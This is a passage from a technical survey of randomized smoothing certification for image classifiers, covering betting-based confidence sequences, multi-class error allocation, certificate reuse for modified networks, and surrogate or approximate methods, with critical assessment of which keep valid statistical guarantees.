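*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) instead uses a statistical test on the pilot samples to try to identify the runner-up. If the test succeeds, the procedure bounds p_A and p_B on fresh samples. Otherwise, it falls back on 1 − p_A. The test can pick the wrong runner-up with probability up to α, so that probability must count toward the same total error budget.

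Voráček argues that splitting α into two shares is enough. His procedure fixes class A, then computes an upper bound for whichever other class has the highest count. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) argue that α must instead be divided by the number of classes, because α/2 gives incorrect coverage, and they give a multinomial counterexample.

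A certificate needs only its bounds on p_A and p_B to hold, where B is the true runner-up. Their objection would be right if the intervals for all classes had to hold at once. An upper bound computed from B's own count is below p_B with probability at most α/2. The most frequent rival in the sample has a count at least as high as B's, and a higher count gives a higher upper bound, so that rival's bound is also below p_B with probability at most α/2, even if the rival is not B. Adding the α/2 for the bound on p_A gives a total error probability of at most α. The argument requires class A to be fixed before the test samples are drawn, which a separate pilot batch ensures.

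### Grouping classes before testing

Delattre and colleagues reduce the correction with a class-partitioning method. It uses a pilot batch to sort the classes into a few groups:

1. Draw 100 pilot samples and find the two most frequent classes.
2. Put all other classes into one combined group.
3. While the combined group has more pilot samples than the second most frequent class, take out its most frequent class and treat that class separately.
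4. Draw fresh samples and count how many fall in each group.
5. Compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other group, each with an allowance of α divided by the number of groups, including the top class.
6. Use the highest of the upper bounds in place of p_B.

Suppose the pilot counts are 60 for class A, 15 for B, 10 for C and a total of 15 for many other classes. The combined group starts with every class except A and B. Its 25 samples exceed B's 15, so the method moves C into its own group. The remaining 15 samples do not exceed B's count, so the method stops with four groups. On ImageNet, each bound then gets α/4 instead of α/1,000. If the true probabilities match these counts, the radius could approach 0.64σ, compared with 0.25σ from p_A alone.

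The certificate is valid because a group's probability is at least as high as that of any class in it. The groups also depend only on the pilot samples, so the fresh counts still follow binomial distributions.

In the experiments, the method usually produced three to five groups. With that many groups, it needs a little over half as many samples as a correction for 1,000 classes to reach the same precision. Delattre and colleagues tested it with 10,000 samples per image on 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and report the results as certified accuracy curves. At high noise levels, the method did about as well as the correction over all classes, which did better than bounding p_A alone. At low noise levels, bounding p_A alone was the better of the two older methods, and the new method stayed close to it. In intermediate cases, the new method did better than both, with slightly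 larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

The comparison leaves out the two-way division that Delattre and colleagues consider invalid. If the argument for that division is correct, the division always gives a radius at least as large as the others do from the same fresh samples, because each bound gets α/2 instead of α/3 or less, and no single class can have a higher count than the group that contains it. The advantage is modest, since a bound at α/5 needs only about 16% more samples than one at α/2 for the same precision.

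The two-way division also works with a confidence sequence. Half of α goes to the lower bounds on p_A and half to the upper bounds on p_B, with each half spread over the checks. The upper bound can use whichever rival is most frequent at each check, because that rival's count is at least as high as the true runner-up's. Giving up early requires an upper bound on p_A and a lower bound on p_B. The lower bound can safely use a rival chosen from the pilot samples, because that rival's true probability cannot exceed p_B. Using the most frequent rival instead would be unsafe, because its count may be high by chance.

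## Confidence sequences built from betting

The union-bound sequence can stop only at its scheduled checks, because each check uses part of the error allowance α. Voráček gives a second sequence that can stop after any sample and doesn't divide α. It is based on an imaginary game in which someone bets on whether the classifier will return the guessed class for the next noisy sample. The payouts make the game fair if p_A equals a candidate value p. If the bettor still makes a lot of money, p is probably wrong.

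### A game that is fair at one probability

A noisy sample is a success if the classifier assigns it the guessed class. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each sample, divides all her money between success and failure. In the game for the candidate p, a success pays 1/p times the amount she bet on success, and a failure pays 1/(1 − p) times the amount she bet on failure. She loses the money she bet on the other outcome.

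If she puts a fraction q on success, a success multiplies her wealth by q/p and a failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). When the true probability of success is p, the average factor is

p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

So she can expect neither a gain nor a loss, however she divides the money.

If the true probability is not p, she can profit. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the game pays out as if it were fair. A bettor who puts 51% of her money on heads and the rest on tails gains 2% with each head and loses 2% with each tail. After 51 heads in 100 tosses, her wealth has grown by a factor of 1.02⁵¹ · 0.98⁴⁹, or about 1.02. (Voráček's figure is 1.04, because he divides by 1.02 after a loss instead of multiplying by 0.98.) Her wealth grows exponentially but slowly, taking about 35,000 tosses to increase by a factor of 1,000.

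Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the probability that a bettor becomes rich by luck. If her wealth starts at 1, can't become negative and has no expected gain, the probability that it ever reaches a is at most 1/a. This is because her expected wealth is still at most 1 if she stops playing as soon as she has a, so the probability that she ends up with a or more is at most 1/a.

The procedure rejects p once the wealth in the game for p reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001. In the game for the true p_A, this happens with probability at most α, no matter how long sampling continues. The values of p not yet rejected form a confidence sequence.

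### Stakes for an unknown probability

A bettor who knew the true probability q of success would follow the Kelly criterion and bet the fraction q of her wealth on success, because this makes her wealth grow fastest in the long run. If she maximised her expected wealth instead, she would bet everything on one outcome and lose it all at the first sample that went the other way.

In certification q is p_A, which nobody knows. Using the share of successes so far would also ruin her quickly, because after one sample that share is either 0 or 1. Voráček uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate instead. After H successes in t samples, the next stake on success is

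(H + 0.5)/(t + 1).

It starts at one half, approaches the observed share, and never reaches 0 or 1. Let Q_t be the product of the fractions that the bettor put on the outcomes that occurred. Her wealth after t samples is then

W_t(p) = Q_t / (p^H · (1 − p)^(t − H)).

The candidate p appears only in the denominator. The bettor places the same stakes for every p and only the payouts differ, so one run of bets tests all values of p at once. The logarithm of W_t(p) is a convex function of p with its minimum at the observed share H/t. The values of p not yet rejected therefore form an interval around H/t, and a binary search finds each end.

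For a target radius r, the procedure needs only the game at the threshold p = Φ(r/σ). It certifies the input if the wealth reaches 1/α while the observed share is above the threshold, and gives up if the wealth reaches 1/β while the share is below it. If the true p_A is too low to support r, it lies further from the observed share than the threshold does whenever the procedure certifies the input, so the wealth in the game for p_A is larger and also exceeds 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in that game ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the probability of a false certificate is also at most α.

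The order of the successes and failures does not affect the wealth, so one can compute in advance, for every t, how many successes are enough to certify. Voráček shows that computing this table for up to N samples takes at most 2N short steps, so the statistics add almost no computation beyond the forward passes.

### When every sample agrees

For a target radius of σ, the threshold is 0.8413. At α = 0.001, a test with a sample size fixed in advance needs only 40 successes in 40 samples, because 0.8413⁴⁰ is just below 0.001. The betting sequence needs 55 successes in 55 samples.

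The first stake on success is 0.5, so the first success lowers the wealth to 0.5/0.8413, or 0.59. The next two stakes, 0.75 and 0.83, are also below the threshold, and the wealth falls to 0.52. From the fourth sample on, each success increases the wealth. It passes 1 at the 11th sample and reaches 89 after 40. It is 862 after 54 samples and 1,016 after 55, when the procedure certifies the input.

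A bettor who knew that p_A was 1 would bet everything on success from the start and reach 1,000 at the 40th sample. A bettor who has to learn how much to bet takes 15 more. The union-bound sequence that checks at powers of two stops at 64 samples in this case. With Voráček's schedule, where the sample count grows by a factor of 1.1 between checks, it stops at about 80.

Sampling ends sooner for inputs that clearly fail. Five failures in a row raise the wealth at this threshold to about 2,400, which is enough to give up with β = 0.001. With checks at powers of two, it takes eight failures in a row.

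Being free to stop at any time reduces the largest radius that can be certified. After t successes in a row, the lower bound is about (α/√(πt))^(1/t), compared with α^(1/t) for a fixed sample size. The largest certifiable radius is therefore 1.32σ instead of 1.50σ with 100 samples, and 3.65σ instead of 3.81σ with 100,000.

### How fast the interval narrows

Voráček proves that the width of the interval after t samples is at most of order

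√((log(1/α) + log t)/t),

and that some inputs attain this width. The term log t comes from learning the stakes. Compared with the best constant stake in hindsight, the bettor's wealth is smaller by a factor of at most about √(πt), so the evidence has to make up an extra ½ · log(πt). The union-bound sequence has log log t in the same place and is therefore narrower for a large enough t. Voráček notes that other betting strategies also achieve the log log rate.

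At practical sample sizes, the two kinds of sequence are close. With 1,024 samples and a threshold of 0.8413, the betting sequence needs 913 successes to certify an input. The union-bound sequence needs 911 if it checks at powers of two, or about 916 if it checks each time the sample count grows by 10%. If an input narrowly misses at 1,024 samples, the betting sequence can certify it only a few samples later, without waiting for the next power of two.

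### Wald's test and the lowest possible cost

Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test shows how few samples any such procedure could use. It assumes that the tester knows the threshold p and the true probability q, and only has to prove that the samples come from q. In the betting game, the bettor always puts the fraction q on success, and her wealth is the probability of the observed samples under q divided by their probability under p.

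The logarithm of this wealth grows on average by

KL(q, p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

per sample. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples from q can be told apart from samples from p. It is zero only if q = p. The wealth has to reach 1/α, so the test takes about

log(1/α) / KL(q, p)

samples on average. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test can do better if it keeps its false-certificate rate at α and eventually certifies every input above the threshold. Allowing a missed-certificate rate of 0.001 lowers this bound by only about 0.2%. Wald and Wolfowitz had already proved in 1948 that Wald's test has the smallest expected sample size of all tests with the same error rates.

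The table shows the formula's results for a target radius of σ. The last column gives the betting sequence's average, estimated from its wealth formula without pilot samples.

| True p_A | Lowest possible cost, α = 0.001 | Lowest possible cost, α = 0.000001 | Betting sequence, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 44 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 52 | 104 | 67 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 240 | 160 |
| 0.85 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 42,000 |
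| 0.842 | 4.3 million | 8.6 million | 9 million |

Reducing α from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the minimum number of samples, because log(1/α) doubles. The distance from p_A to the threshold of 0.8413 matters far more. When that distance is small, KL(q, p) is roughly (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so the minimum grows without limit as p_A approaches the threshold.

A tester who does not know q needs somewhat more samples. Agrawal, Ramdas and Ram extend a 1964 result by Farrell, which implies that the expected number of samples near the threshold must grow at least like log log(1/KL) divided by KL, apart from rare exceptions. The number of samples grows at this rate for the union-bound sequence and like log(1/KL) divided by KL for the betting sequence. In the table, betting needs about a third more samples than the ideal at p_A = 0.95 and about twice as many at 0.842.

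This makes a maximum number of samples essential, because without one even the average number used over a test set may be infinite. If p_A is spread evenly around the threshold, the share of inputs within a small distance of it is proportional to that distance, but the number of samples each one needs grows with the inverse square of its distance. With a maximum of N samples, the contribution of these inputs to the average grows roughly like √N, so quadrupling N roughly doubles it.

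### Sample counts on CIFAR-10

Voráček used CIFAR-10 to compare both confidence sequences with CERTIFYADP, the staged test by Horváth and colleagues. Each method tested whether an image could be certified at a given radius with α = 0.001. He trained the base classifier, a 40-layer network, for 120 epochs on images with the same noise he used for certification. He then retrained the network with the same settings and repeated the comparison.

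One set of experiments used Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and measured the radius in Euclidean (ℓ2) distance. The other used uniform noise within a box and measured the radius in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The formula linking p_A to the radius differs between the two, but in both cases the test only has to decide whether p_A is above a threshold. The table gives the mean number of samples per image.

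| Setting | Radius | CERTIFYADP | Union bound | Betting | Reduction from CERTIFYADP to betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, first network | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 | 3.7-fold |
| | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 | 1.7-fold |
| | 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 | 2.2-fold |
| ℓ2, retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 | 1.9-fold |
| | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 | 1.4-fold |
| | 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 | 1.2-fold |
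| ℓ1, first network | 0.5 | 423 | 150 | 138 | 3.1-fold |
| | 1 | 3,520 | 2,926 | 2,680 | 1.3-fold |
| | 1.5 | 3,823 | 3,144 | 3,007 | 1.3-fold |
| ℓ1, retrained | 0.5 | 1,370 | 806 | 592 | 2.3-fold |
| | 1 | 4,790 | 4,327 | 4,055 | 1.2-fold |
| | 1.5 | 8,463 | 5,795 | 5,822 | 1.5-fold |

Betting needed fewer samples than CERTIFYADP in all twelve comparisons, which is good evidence that stopping at any time saves samples. The size of the saving is less certain, since the largest reduction shrank from 3.7-fold to 1.9-fold after retraining. Most reductions were below twofold. On the first network at radius 0.5, running time fell proportionally less than the sample count, from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds per image.

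The difference between the two confidence sequences is small. Betting needed fewer samples than the union bound in ten of the twelve comparisons and slightly more in the other two, which were at the largest radius on both retrained networks. Several of these gaps are no larger than the reported variation. For example, at radius 0.5 on the first ℓ2 network, betting averaged 531 ± 157 samples and the union bound averaged 635 ± 157.

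A few hard images can account for much of an average. If the test used 500 images, the usual number in this literature, the gap of 1,445 samples between CERTIFYADP and betting in the first row equals the number of samples that about six images use in CERTIFYADP's last stage, which draws 120,000 per image. The averages therefore also depend on the maximum number of samples allowed per image. CERTIFYADP abstains after 131,200, but Voráček's description of the experiment does not state a maximum for the confidence sequences. A lower maximum would favour them, while a higher one would let them use more samples on images where CERTIFYADP abstains.

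The tables also omit how many images each method certified. Voráček considers comparing robustness curves pointless here because the methods do not try to certify anything beyond the target radius. But the number of images certified at that radius would show whether the methods abstained equally often.

### Choosing the class

Voráček's betting algorithm takes a stream of successes and failures as input, so the class that counts as a success must be chosen beforehand. His error analysis does not include this choice. If the class is chosen using a separate pilot batch, the analysis can leave the choice out without understating the risk of a false certificate, because α already covers certifying the wrong class, as in CERTIFY.

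A wrong guess can still cause a missed certificate, and neither β nor the stopping rule accounts for this. The probability of a wrong guess is easy to control when the target radius is known. If the target is σ, p_A is at the threshold of 0.8413, and a single rival has the remaining probability, a majority vote over 15 pilot samples picks the rival in about 0.09% of runs. A higher p_A or more rivals would make a wrong guess even rarer.

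The customary 100 pilot samples are therefore more than this test needs, and they would outnumber the test's own samples on an input that it can certify after 55. It is unclear from the benchmark tables whether their counts include pilot samples. If the counts omit 100 pilot samples for each method, adding them lowers the 3.7-fold reduction to 3.3-fold.

Always testing the class that leads so far would remove the need for a pilot batch. As in CERTIFY, this could raise the error rate towards 2α, but running the test at α/2 would make up for it. At p_A = 0.95 and a target of σ, the stricter test needs about 12 extra samples, slightly fewer than the 15 in the pilot batch.

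### Stopping at a chosen precision

Users who have no target radius can also use a confidence sequence, stopping once the interval for p_A is narrow enough. Voráček tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images with the ℓ2 network, σ = 1 and a two-sided confidence level of 0.999. The table gives the average number of samples needed for the interval to become narrower than the chosen width.

| Width of the interval for p_A | Staged test | Union bound | Betting |
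|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 768,560 | 197,628 | 199,771 |
| 0.02 | 94,900 | 49,198 | 47,215 |
| 0.03 | 81,080 | 21,513 | 20,918 |

The two confidence sequences differed by at most about 4%, and both needed roughly four times as many samples to halve the width. The staged test took two to four times as many samples as betting. It can stop only at the sizes on its list, so it overshoots by different amounts at different widths. Its average of 768,560 is far above the usual maximum of 131,200, so Voráček must have extended the list for this test.

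On the same type of network, testing a target radius took a few thousand samples on average, while estimating p_A to within 0.01 took about 200,000, twice the conventional fixed budget.

Voráček offers this stopping rule as a rigorous replacement for Chen and colleagues' approximate limit on the lost radius. But intervals of equal width in probability can have different widths in radius. An interval from 0.60 to 0.61 spans 0.03σ in radius, while one from 0.98 to 0.99 spans 0.27σ. A rule for the radius would have to convert both ends of the interval to radii and stop when they differ by at most, say, 0.05.

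This rule fails for the easiest inputs. If all samples agree, the upper end of the interval remains at 1, which corresponds to an infinite radius, so sampling never stops. One remedy is to replace the upper radius with the largest radius a full budget could certify, which is 3.81σ for 100,000 samples. With σ = 1, the lower radius would then have to reach 3.76. The betting sequence needs about 160,000 samples to reach it, while Chen and colleagues' scheme uses 82,000 for the same input. The guarantee is therefore useful at moderate p_A, but near p_A = 1, where their scheme gains most of its advantage, it takes more samples than the full budget.

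### From votes to class scores

Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 for each class and return the class with the highest score. Counting votes records only the returned class, so a noisy copy on which class A scores 0.51 counts the same as one on which it scores 0.99.

The smoothing theorem also holds when the average score of class A under noise replaces p_A, because its worst-case argument applies to any function with values between 0 and 1. The certificate then covers a different smoothed classifier, which returns the class with the highest average score, so a deployed system has to use the same rule.

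Clopper-Pearson bounds do not apply to scores, which can take any value in the range, but betting does. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, let the bettor choose a number λ before each observation X and multiply her wealth by

1 + λ · (X − m),

where m is the candidate for the average. The range for λ runs from −1/(1 − m) to 1/m, so that her wealth cannot become negative. If the true average is m, the expected factor is 1 whatever the distribution of the scores, and Ville's inequality applies as before. When X can only be 0 or 1, setting λ = (q − m)/(m(1 − m)) gives exactly the game for votes.

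The interval is valid for any stake chosen before the next observation, and better stakes make it narrower. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use this in robot testing, where they set the stakes with the help of simulators. The interval remains valid even if the simulators are poor. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the older Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of such betting.

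Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend splitting the starting money between two bettors, one who expects the true average to be above m and one who expects it to be below. The stakes increase when the observations so far have varied little. Finding the ends of the interval requires a numerical search. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a simpler empirical Bernstein sequence with a closed formula. It estimates the variance from the data and takes less than 1/500 of the computing time of an earlier version.

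In their simulations, the split-money method performed about as well as the others on fair coin tosses, which have the highest possible variance, and clearly better on skewed data with little variation. Scores can offer this advantage over votes because, for a given average, votes have the largest variance possible for values between 0 and 1.

#### When scores help

Using scores instead of votes could save many samples near the threshold. Suppose class A has an average score of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the target radius is σ. The required number of samples is roughly proportional to the variance, which is 0.0225 for these scores and 0.1275 for votes with the same average. This suggests a lower limit of about 4,000 samples for scores, compared with 24,000 for votes.

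On easy inputs, however, scores can be worse than votes. Suppose the network gives class A a score of exactly 0.9 on every noisy copy. Every vote then goes to A, and the betting sequence for votes certifies a radius of σ after 55 samples. With scores, even the largest permitted stake multiplies the wealth by at most 0.9/0.8413, or 1.07, per sample, so the wealth needs at least 103 samples to reach 1,000. Because the average score is only 0.9, scores also can't certify a radius above 1.28σ however many samples the user draws, while the radius from votes can grow without limit in this example.

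The scores can also support a larger radius than the votes. If class A gets 0.9 on 60% of the noisy copies and narrowly loses with 0.45 on the rest, its share of the votes is 0.6 and its average score is 0.72. With unlimited samples, using scores instead of votes raises the radius from 0.25σ to 0.58σ. Whether scores improve the certificate therefore depends on the network and the input as well as the variance.

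#### A test with 100 to 500 samples

*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) applies the closed-form sequence to class scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It takes one number from each noisy sample, the score of the top class minus the highest other score, and uses all of α to bound the average of that number, instead of dividing α among separate bounds for all the classes.

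This is valid because the average of each sample's highest rival score is at least as high as any single rival's average score. The bound can therefore only understate the true margin between the top class and the runner-up, and it does so most when the runner-up differs from sample to sample.

For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the gains were modest. Certified accuracy at a margin of 0.5 rose from 15.7% to 17.3% with 100 samples and from 32.2% to 32.9% with 500. The tables label the 0.5 as a radius, but Liang says that the accuracy curves show margins. The advantage shrinks with more samples because the penalty for dividing α also shrinks.

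Liang reports larger gains for the second method. With 100 samples, certified accuracy at the highest tabulated value, 0.9, rose from 25.9% to 34.7%. This method applies Φ⁻¹ to each noisy sample's scores and then averages, but the smoothing theorem requires averaging first. Φ⁻¹ is convex above one half, so the average of the transformed scores can be too high.

For example, suppose the top of two classes scores 0.999 on half of the noisy copies and 0.6 on the other half. Its average score is about 0.80, which supports a radius of 0.84σ. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each score before averaging gives 1.67σ, about twice as much. Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with the first terms of a series, which lowers the individual values, but with enough terms the same error remains. The method's accuracy figures are therefore not reliable as certificates.

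The paper's printed formula for the confidence sequence also differs from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's original. It puts the margin of error under a square root and doubles one of its terms. The printed version would still be valid, but it would widen a margin of error of 0.04 to at least 0.2.

Liang evaluated the sequence only at fixed sizes of 100, 300 and 500 samples, where being able to stop early brings no benefit and a bound designed for one sample size would usually be tighter. Liang also did not compare scores with votes on the same network and budget, so the experiments do not show whether betting on scores would certify a target radius with fewer samples than betting on votes.

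## Methods that reuse or replace samples at query time

Staged tests and confidence sequences reduce the number of noisy samples, but every new input still needs some. Several methods avoid most or all of the sampling at query time, when a user submits an input and waits for a certificate. They reuse samples from an earlier certification, train a second network to predict the result of sampling, or approximate that result with a formula. With sampling, each input's certificate has a probability of at most α of being false, and only some of these methods keep that guarantee.

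### Carrying certificates over to a changed network

Developers often modify a network after certifying it. They may store its weights with fewer bits (quantization) or remove the smallest weights (pruning) so that it runs on a small device. The modified network is a new base classifier with its own p_A, so the old certificates no longer apply. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, certify the modified network without repeating the full certification.

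Let d be the probability that the two networks return different classes for the same noisy copy of an input. The modified network returns class A whenever the original does and the two agree, so it returns A with probability at least p_A − d. Its certified radius is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound on p_A − upper bound on d).

The original certification provides the lower bound on p_A. It also stores the class of each noisy copy and the random seeds that generated the noise. To bound d, the new procedure regenerates the same noise, runs only the modified network on it, and counts how often the class differs from the stored one. Using fresh noise would require running both networks, which takes twice as long.

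This saves samples because a probability near 0 is easier to estimate than one near 0.5. In an example by Ugare and colleagues, estimating a probability of 0.5 takes 216,900 samples, while estimating a probability of 0.05 with the same precision takes 41,500. The probability of disagreement is usually below 0.05. After quantization to 8-bit integers, the average upper bound on d from 1,000 samples was 0.009 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for an ImageNet network.

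Suppose the original run used 100,000 samples and gave a lower bound of 0.80 on the top class's probability, and the modified network disagrees with the original on 2 of 1,000 noisy copies. The upper bound on d, the probability that the two networks disagree, is then about 0.011, and the certified radius falls from 0.84σ to 0.80σ. Certifying the modified network from scratch would take about 6,000 samples to reach the same radius.

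The guarantee still applies to each input separately. Over the noise draws of both runs, an input's certificate is false with probability at most 0.002, the sum of the two error allowances of 0.001 each. By the union bound, this holds even though both bounds use the same noise. The guarantee does not assume that the networks are similar, because frequent disagreement only makes the radius smaller. However, the bound on d is invalid if developers tune the modified network to agree with the original on the stored noise.

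If ten modified networks reuse the same stored bound, the probability that at least one of their ten certificates for an image is false is at most 0.011. One overestimate of p_A in the original run can make all ten certificates false, so these errors are not independent.

Subtracting d reduces the radius too much when p_A is close to 1. For a stored bound of 0.999, the radius falls from 3.09σ to 2.41σ even if the original and modified networks agree on all 1,000 noisy copies. Sampling the modified network directly gives 2.50σ if it assigns all 1,000 copies to class A. The procedure therefore switches to ordinary sampling when the stored bound is above a threshold, which Ugare and colleagues set at 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet.

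They compared the time needed to reach the same average certified radius on 500 images, excluding the time for the original certification. For a quantized 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, reuse cut the time from 2.91 hours to 0.71, a 4.1-fold speed-up. On ImageNet, the speed-up was 1.24-fold in one comparison and 1.33-fold in another. Reuse helps more at high noise levels, where fewer inputs have a p_A near 1. For the 110-layer network with 16-bit weights on CIFAR-10, the average speed-up rose from 1.42-fold at σ = 0.25 to 3.02-fold at σ = 1. After pruning 20% of an ImageNet network's weights, reuse was slower than certifying from scratch at two of the three noise levels.

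Reuse could save more samples when the goal is to certify a fixed target radius, a case Ugare and colleagues did not test. Suppose the target radius is σ, which requires p_A to be at least 0.8413, and the stored lower bound on p_A is 0.90. The modified network is then certified at that radius if d is at most 0.0587, and 115 samples without a disagreement are enough to show this. If the true p_A is about 0.903, Wald's formula implies that a test that starts from scratch with the same total error of 0.002 needs at least 390 samples on average. A confidence sequence for d would let the procedure stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

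### A network that predicts the vote counts

A different approach does most of the sampling before deployment. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a surrogate network to predict from a clean image what share of its noisy copies the base classifier would assign to each class. They first drew 100,000 noisy samples for every CIFAR-10 training image, which took 180 to 190 hours. Training the surrogate on the resulting counts took 15 to 70 minutes, depending on its size.

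For a new image, the procedure uses 100 noisy samples to check that the surrogate has predicted the right class. It then multiplies the surrogate's predicted share for that class by 100,000, treats the result as a count of successes, and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound from it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that certification took 18 milliseconds per image with the smallest surrogate, compared with 11,462 milliseconds with 100,000 samples, a speed-up of more than 600-fold. The 18 milliseconds seems to exclude the class check, because certification with 100 samples took 39 milliseconds in the same measurements. Including the check would reduce the speed-up to about 200-fold.

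The certificate has no formal guarantee. A Clopper-Pearson bound allows for random variation in a count of independent trials, but the predicted count does not come from trials on the new image. Suppose p_A is 0.85 and the surrogate predicts 0.95. The procedure treats this as 95,000 successes in 100,000 samples and certifies a radius of 1.62σ, although the true p_A supports only 1.04σ. Setting α = 0.001 does not bound the probability of such an error, because α covers only sampling error.

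That error is large. With σ = 0.25, the smallest surrogate gave a larger radius than 100,000 real samples did for 20.8% of the test images, by an average of 0.139, or 0.56σ. It gave a smaller radius for another 33.1%. The sampled radius is itself too small, but only by a few hundredths of σ at these values of p_A, so many of the surrogate's larger radii must exceed what the theorem supports.

These errors partly cancel when averaged, so the average certified radius understates them. It was 0.390 with the surrogate, 0.435 with 100,000 samples and 0.206 with 100 samples. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's estimates need a stronger mathematical framework and come with no measure of uncertainty.

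### Replacing the samples with a formula

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the noisy forward passes with an analytic approximation, so it doesn't need a trained surrogate. The procedure, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), has four steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how the output of its second-to-last layer changes with each pixel.
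2. Treat this output as a linear function of the noise, and treat the last layer's weights as normally distributed around their trained values. The class scores then approximately follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance.
3. Convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often class A has the highest probability, and apply a Clopper-Pearson bound to the count.

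The draws in step 4 are fast because they don't run the network. The bound accounts only for the randomness of these draws. More draws bring the bound closer to the probability of class A under the Dirichlet distribution, but that probability may differ from the true p_A. The radius doesn't account for error from the approximations in steps 2 and 3.

The paper's theorem about the approximation error cannot supply such an allowance. It bounds the distance between the distributions in steps 2 and 3 if the class scores vary little, but the bound includes a constant that the procedure never computes. The theorem also does not bound the error from treating the network as linear. That linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28, far more than the radii being certified.

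The smoothing theorem does not support reading the certificate as a statement about the linear model instead of the network. The theorem requires one fixed base classifier, but LBS constructs a new linear model for each input.

The reported results suggest that the approximation fails badly. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and a network trained without noisy images, LBS classified and certified 85.4% of the images correctly at a radius of zero, compared with 8.4% for ordinary certification with 100,000 samples. At a radius of 1.0, the figures were 75.2% for LBS and 0% for ordinary certification.

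The paper presents this as an advantage, because LBS does not need noisy training. But with 100,000 samples, ordinary certification succeeds for nearly every image whose true p_A is above about 0.505. If both methods used the same network, then for roughly 77% of the images LBS either put p_A above one half when it was lower or certified a class that the smoothed classifier does not return. Noisy training raised the sampling result to 63.4% but modestly lowered the accuracy of LBS.

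LBS is much faster than ordinary sampling, especially on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a low-cost single-board computer, it cut the time per image from 690.9 seconds to 1.4 for one network, a 494-fold reduction, and from 240.2 seconds to 0.9 for another. On an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, it was 28 and 33 times as fast. These timings measure only the approximation's speed, not whether its certificates are valid.

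### Calibrating a surrogate

Measuring a surrogate's errors and subtracting a suitable margin from its predictions can provide a guarantee. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong et al., 2026) does this with conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to bound the error on a new input.

Their surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they retrain only its last layer. For each training image, the targets are the shares of 10,000 noisy samples assigned to each class. They use a cross-entropy loss, which depends linearly on the target, so random errors in the sampled shares do not bias the training. The Jensen-Shannon loss in *Accelerated Smoothing* lacks this property.

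Calibration uses M images that played no part in training:

1. For each image, record the probability q that the surrogate gives to its top class.
2. Draw noisy samples and compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the true probability of that class, with an allowed error of β.
3. Subtract this bound from q to find how far the surrogate may have overestimated.
4. Sort the M differences and take the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. This is the offset δ.

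For a new image, one pass of the surrogate gives q, and the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(q − δ). If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among them. It therefore exceeds δ with probability at most γ. Adding the error of the Clopper-Pearson bound, Park and colleagues prove that q − δ is above the true p_A with probability at most β + γ. (The β here is a share of the false-certificate rate, not the missed-certificate rate.)

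This probability is over the choice of calibration images, their noise and the new image. The guarantee is marginal, so it limits the average failure rate over inputs but not the rate for any particular input.

#### What "deployment-verifiable" means

The smoothing theorem applies to the smoothed classifier, but a system using RRISE returns the surrogate's class. Park and colleagues call the certificate "deployment-verifiable" because checking whether q − δ exceeds one half connects the two. If q − δ is a valid lower bound on the probability of the surrogate's class under noise, and it exceeds one half, no other class can be more likely, so the smoothed classifier must return the same class. The user can make this check without drawing a sample.

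The user cannot tell whether q − δ is a valid bound for this image. The guarantee also limits the failure rate across all inputs, not among certified inputs alone. Suppose it allows failures on 25% of inputs, and 40% of inputs receive a positive radius. If every failure fell on an input with a positive radius, 62.5% of the certificates could be false without violating the guarantee.

#### How close the results come to sampling

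Park and colleagues compared RRISE with 10,000 noisy samples per image on four data sets. They counted an image if the method classified it correctly and certified any positive radius.

| Data set | 10,000 samples | RRISE | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 0.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% | 0.55 |

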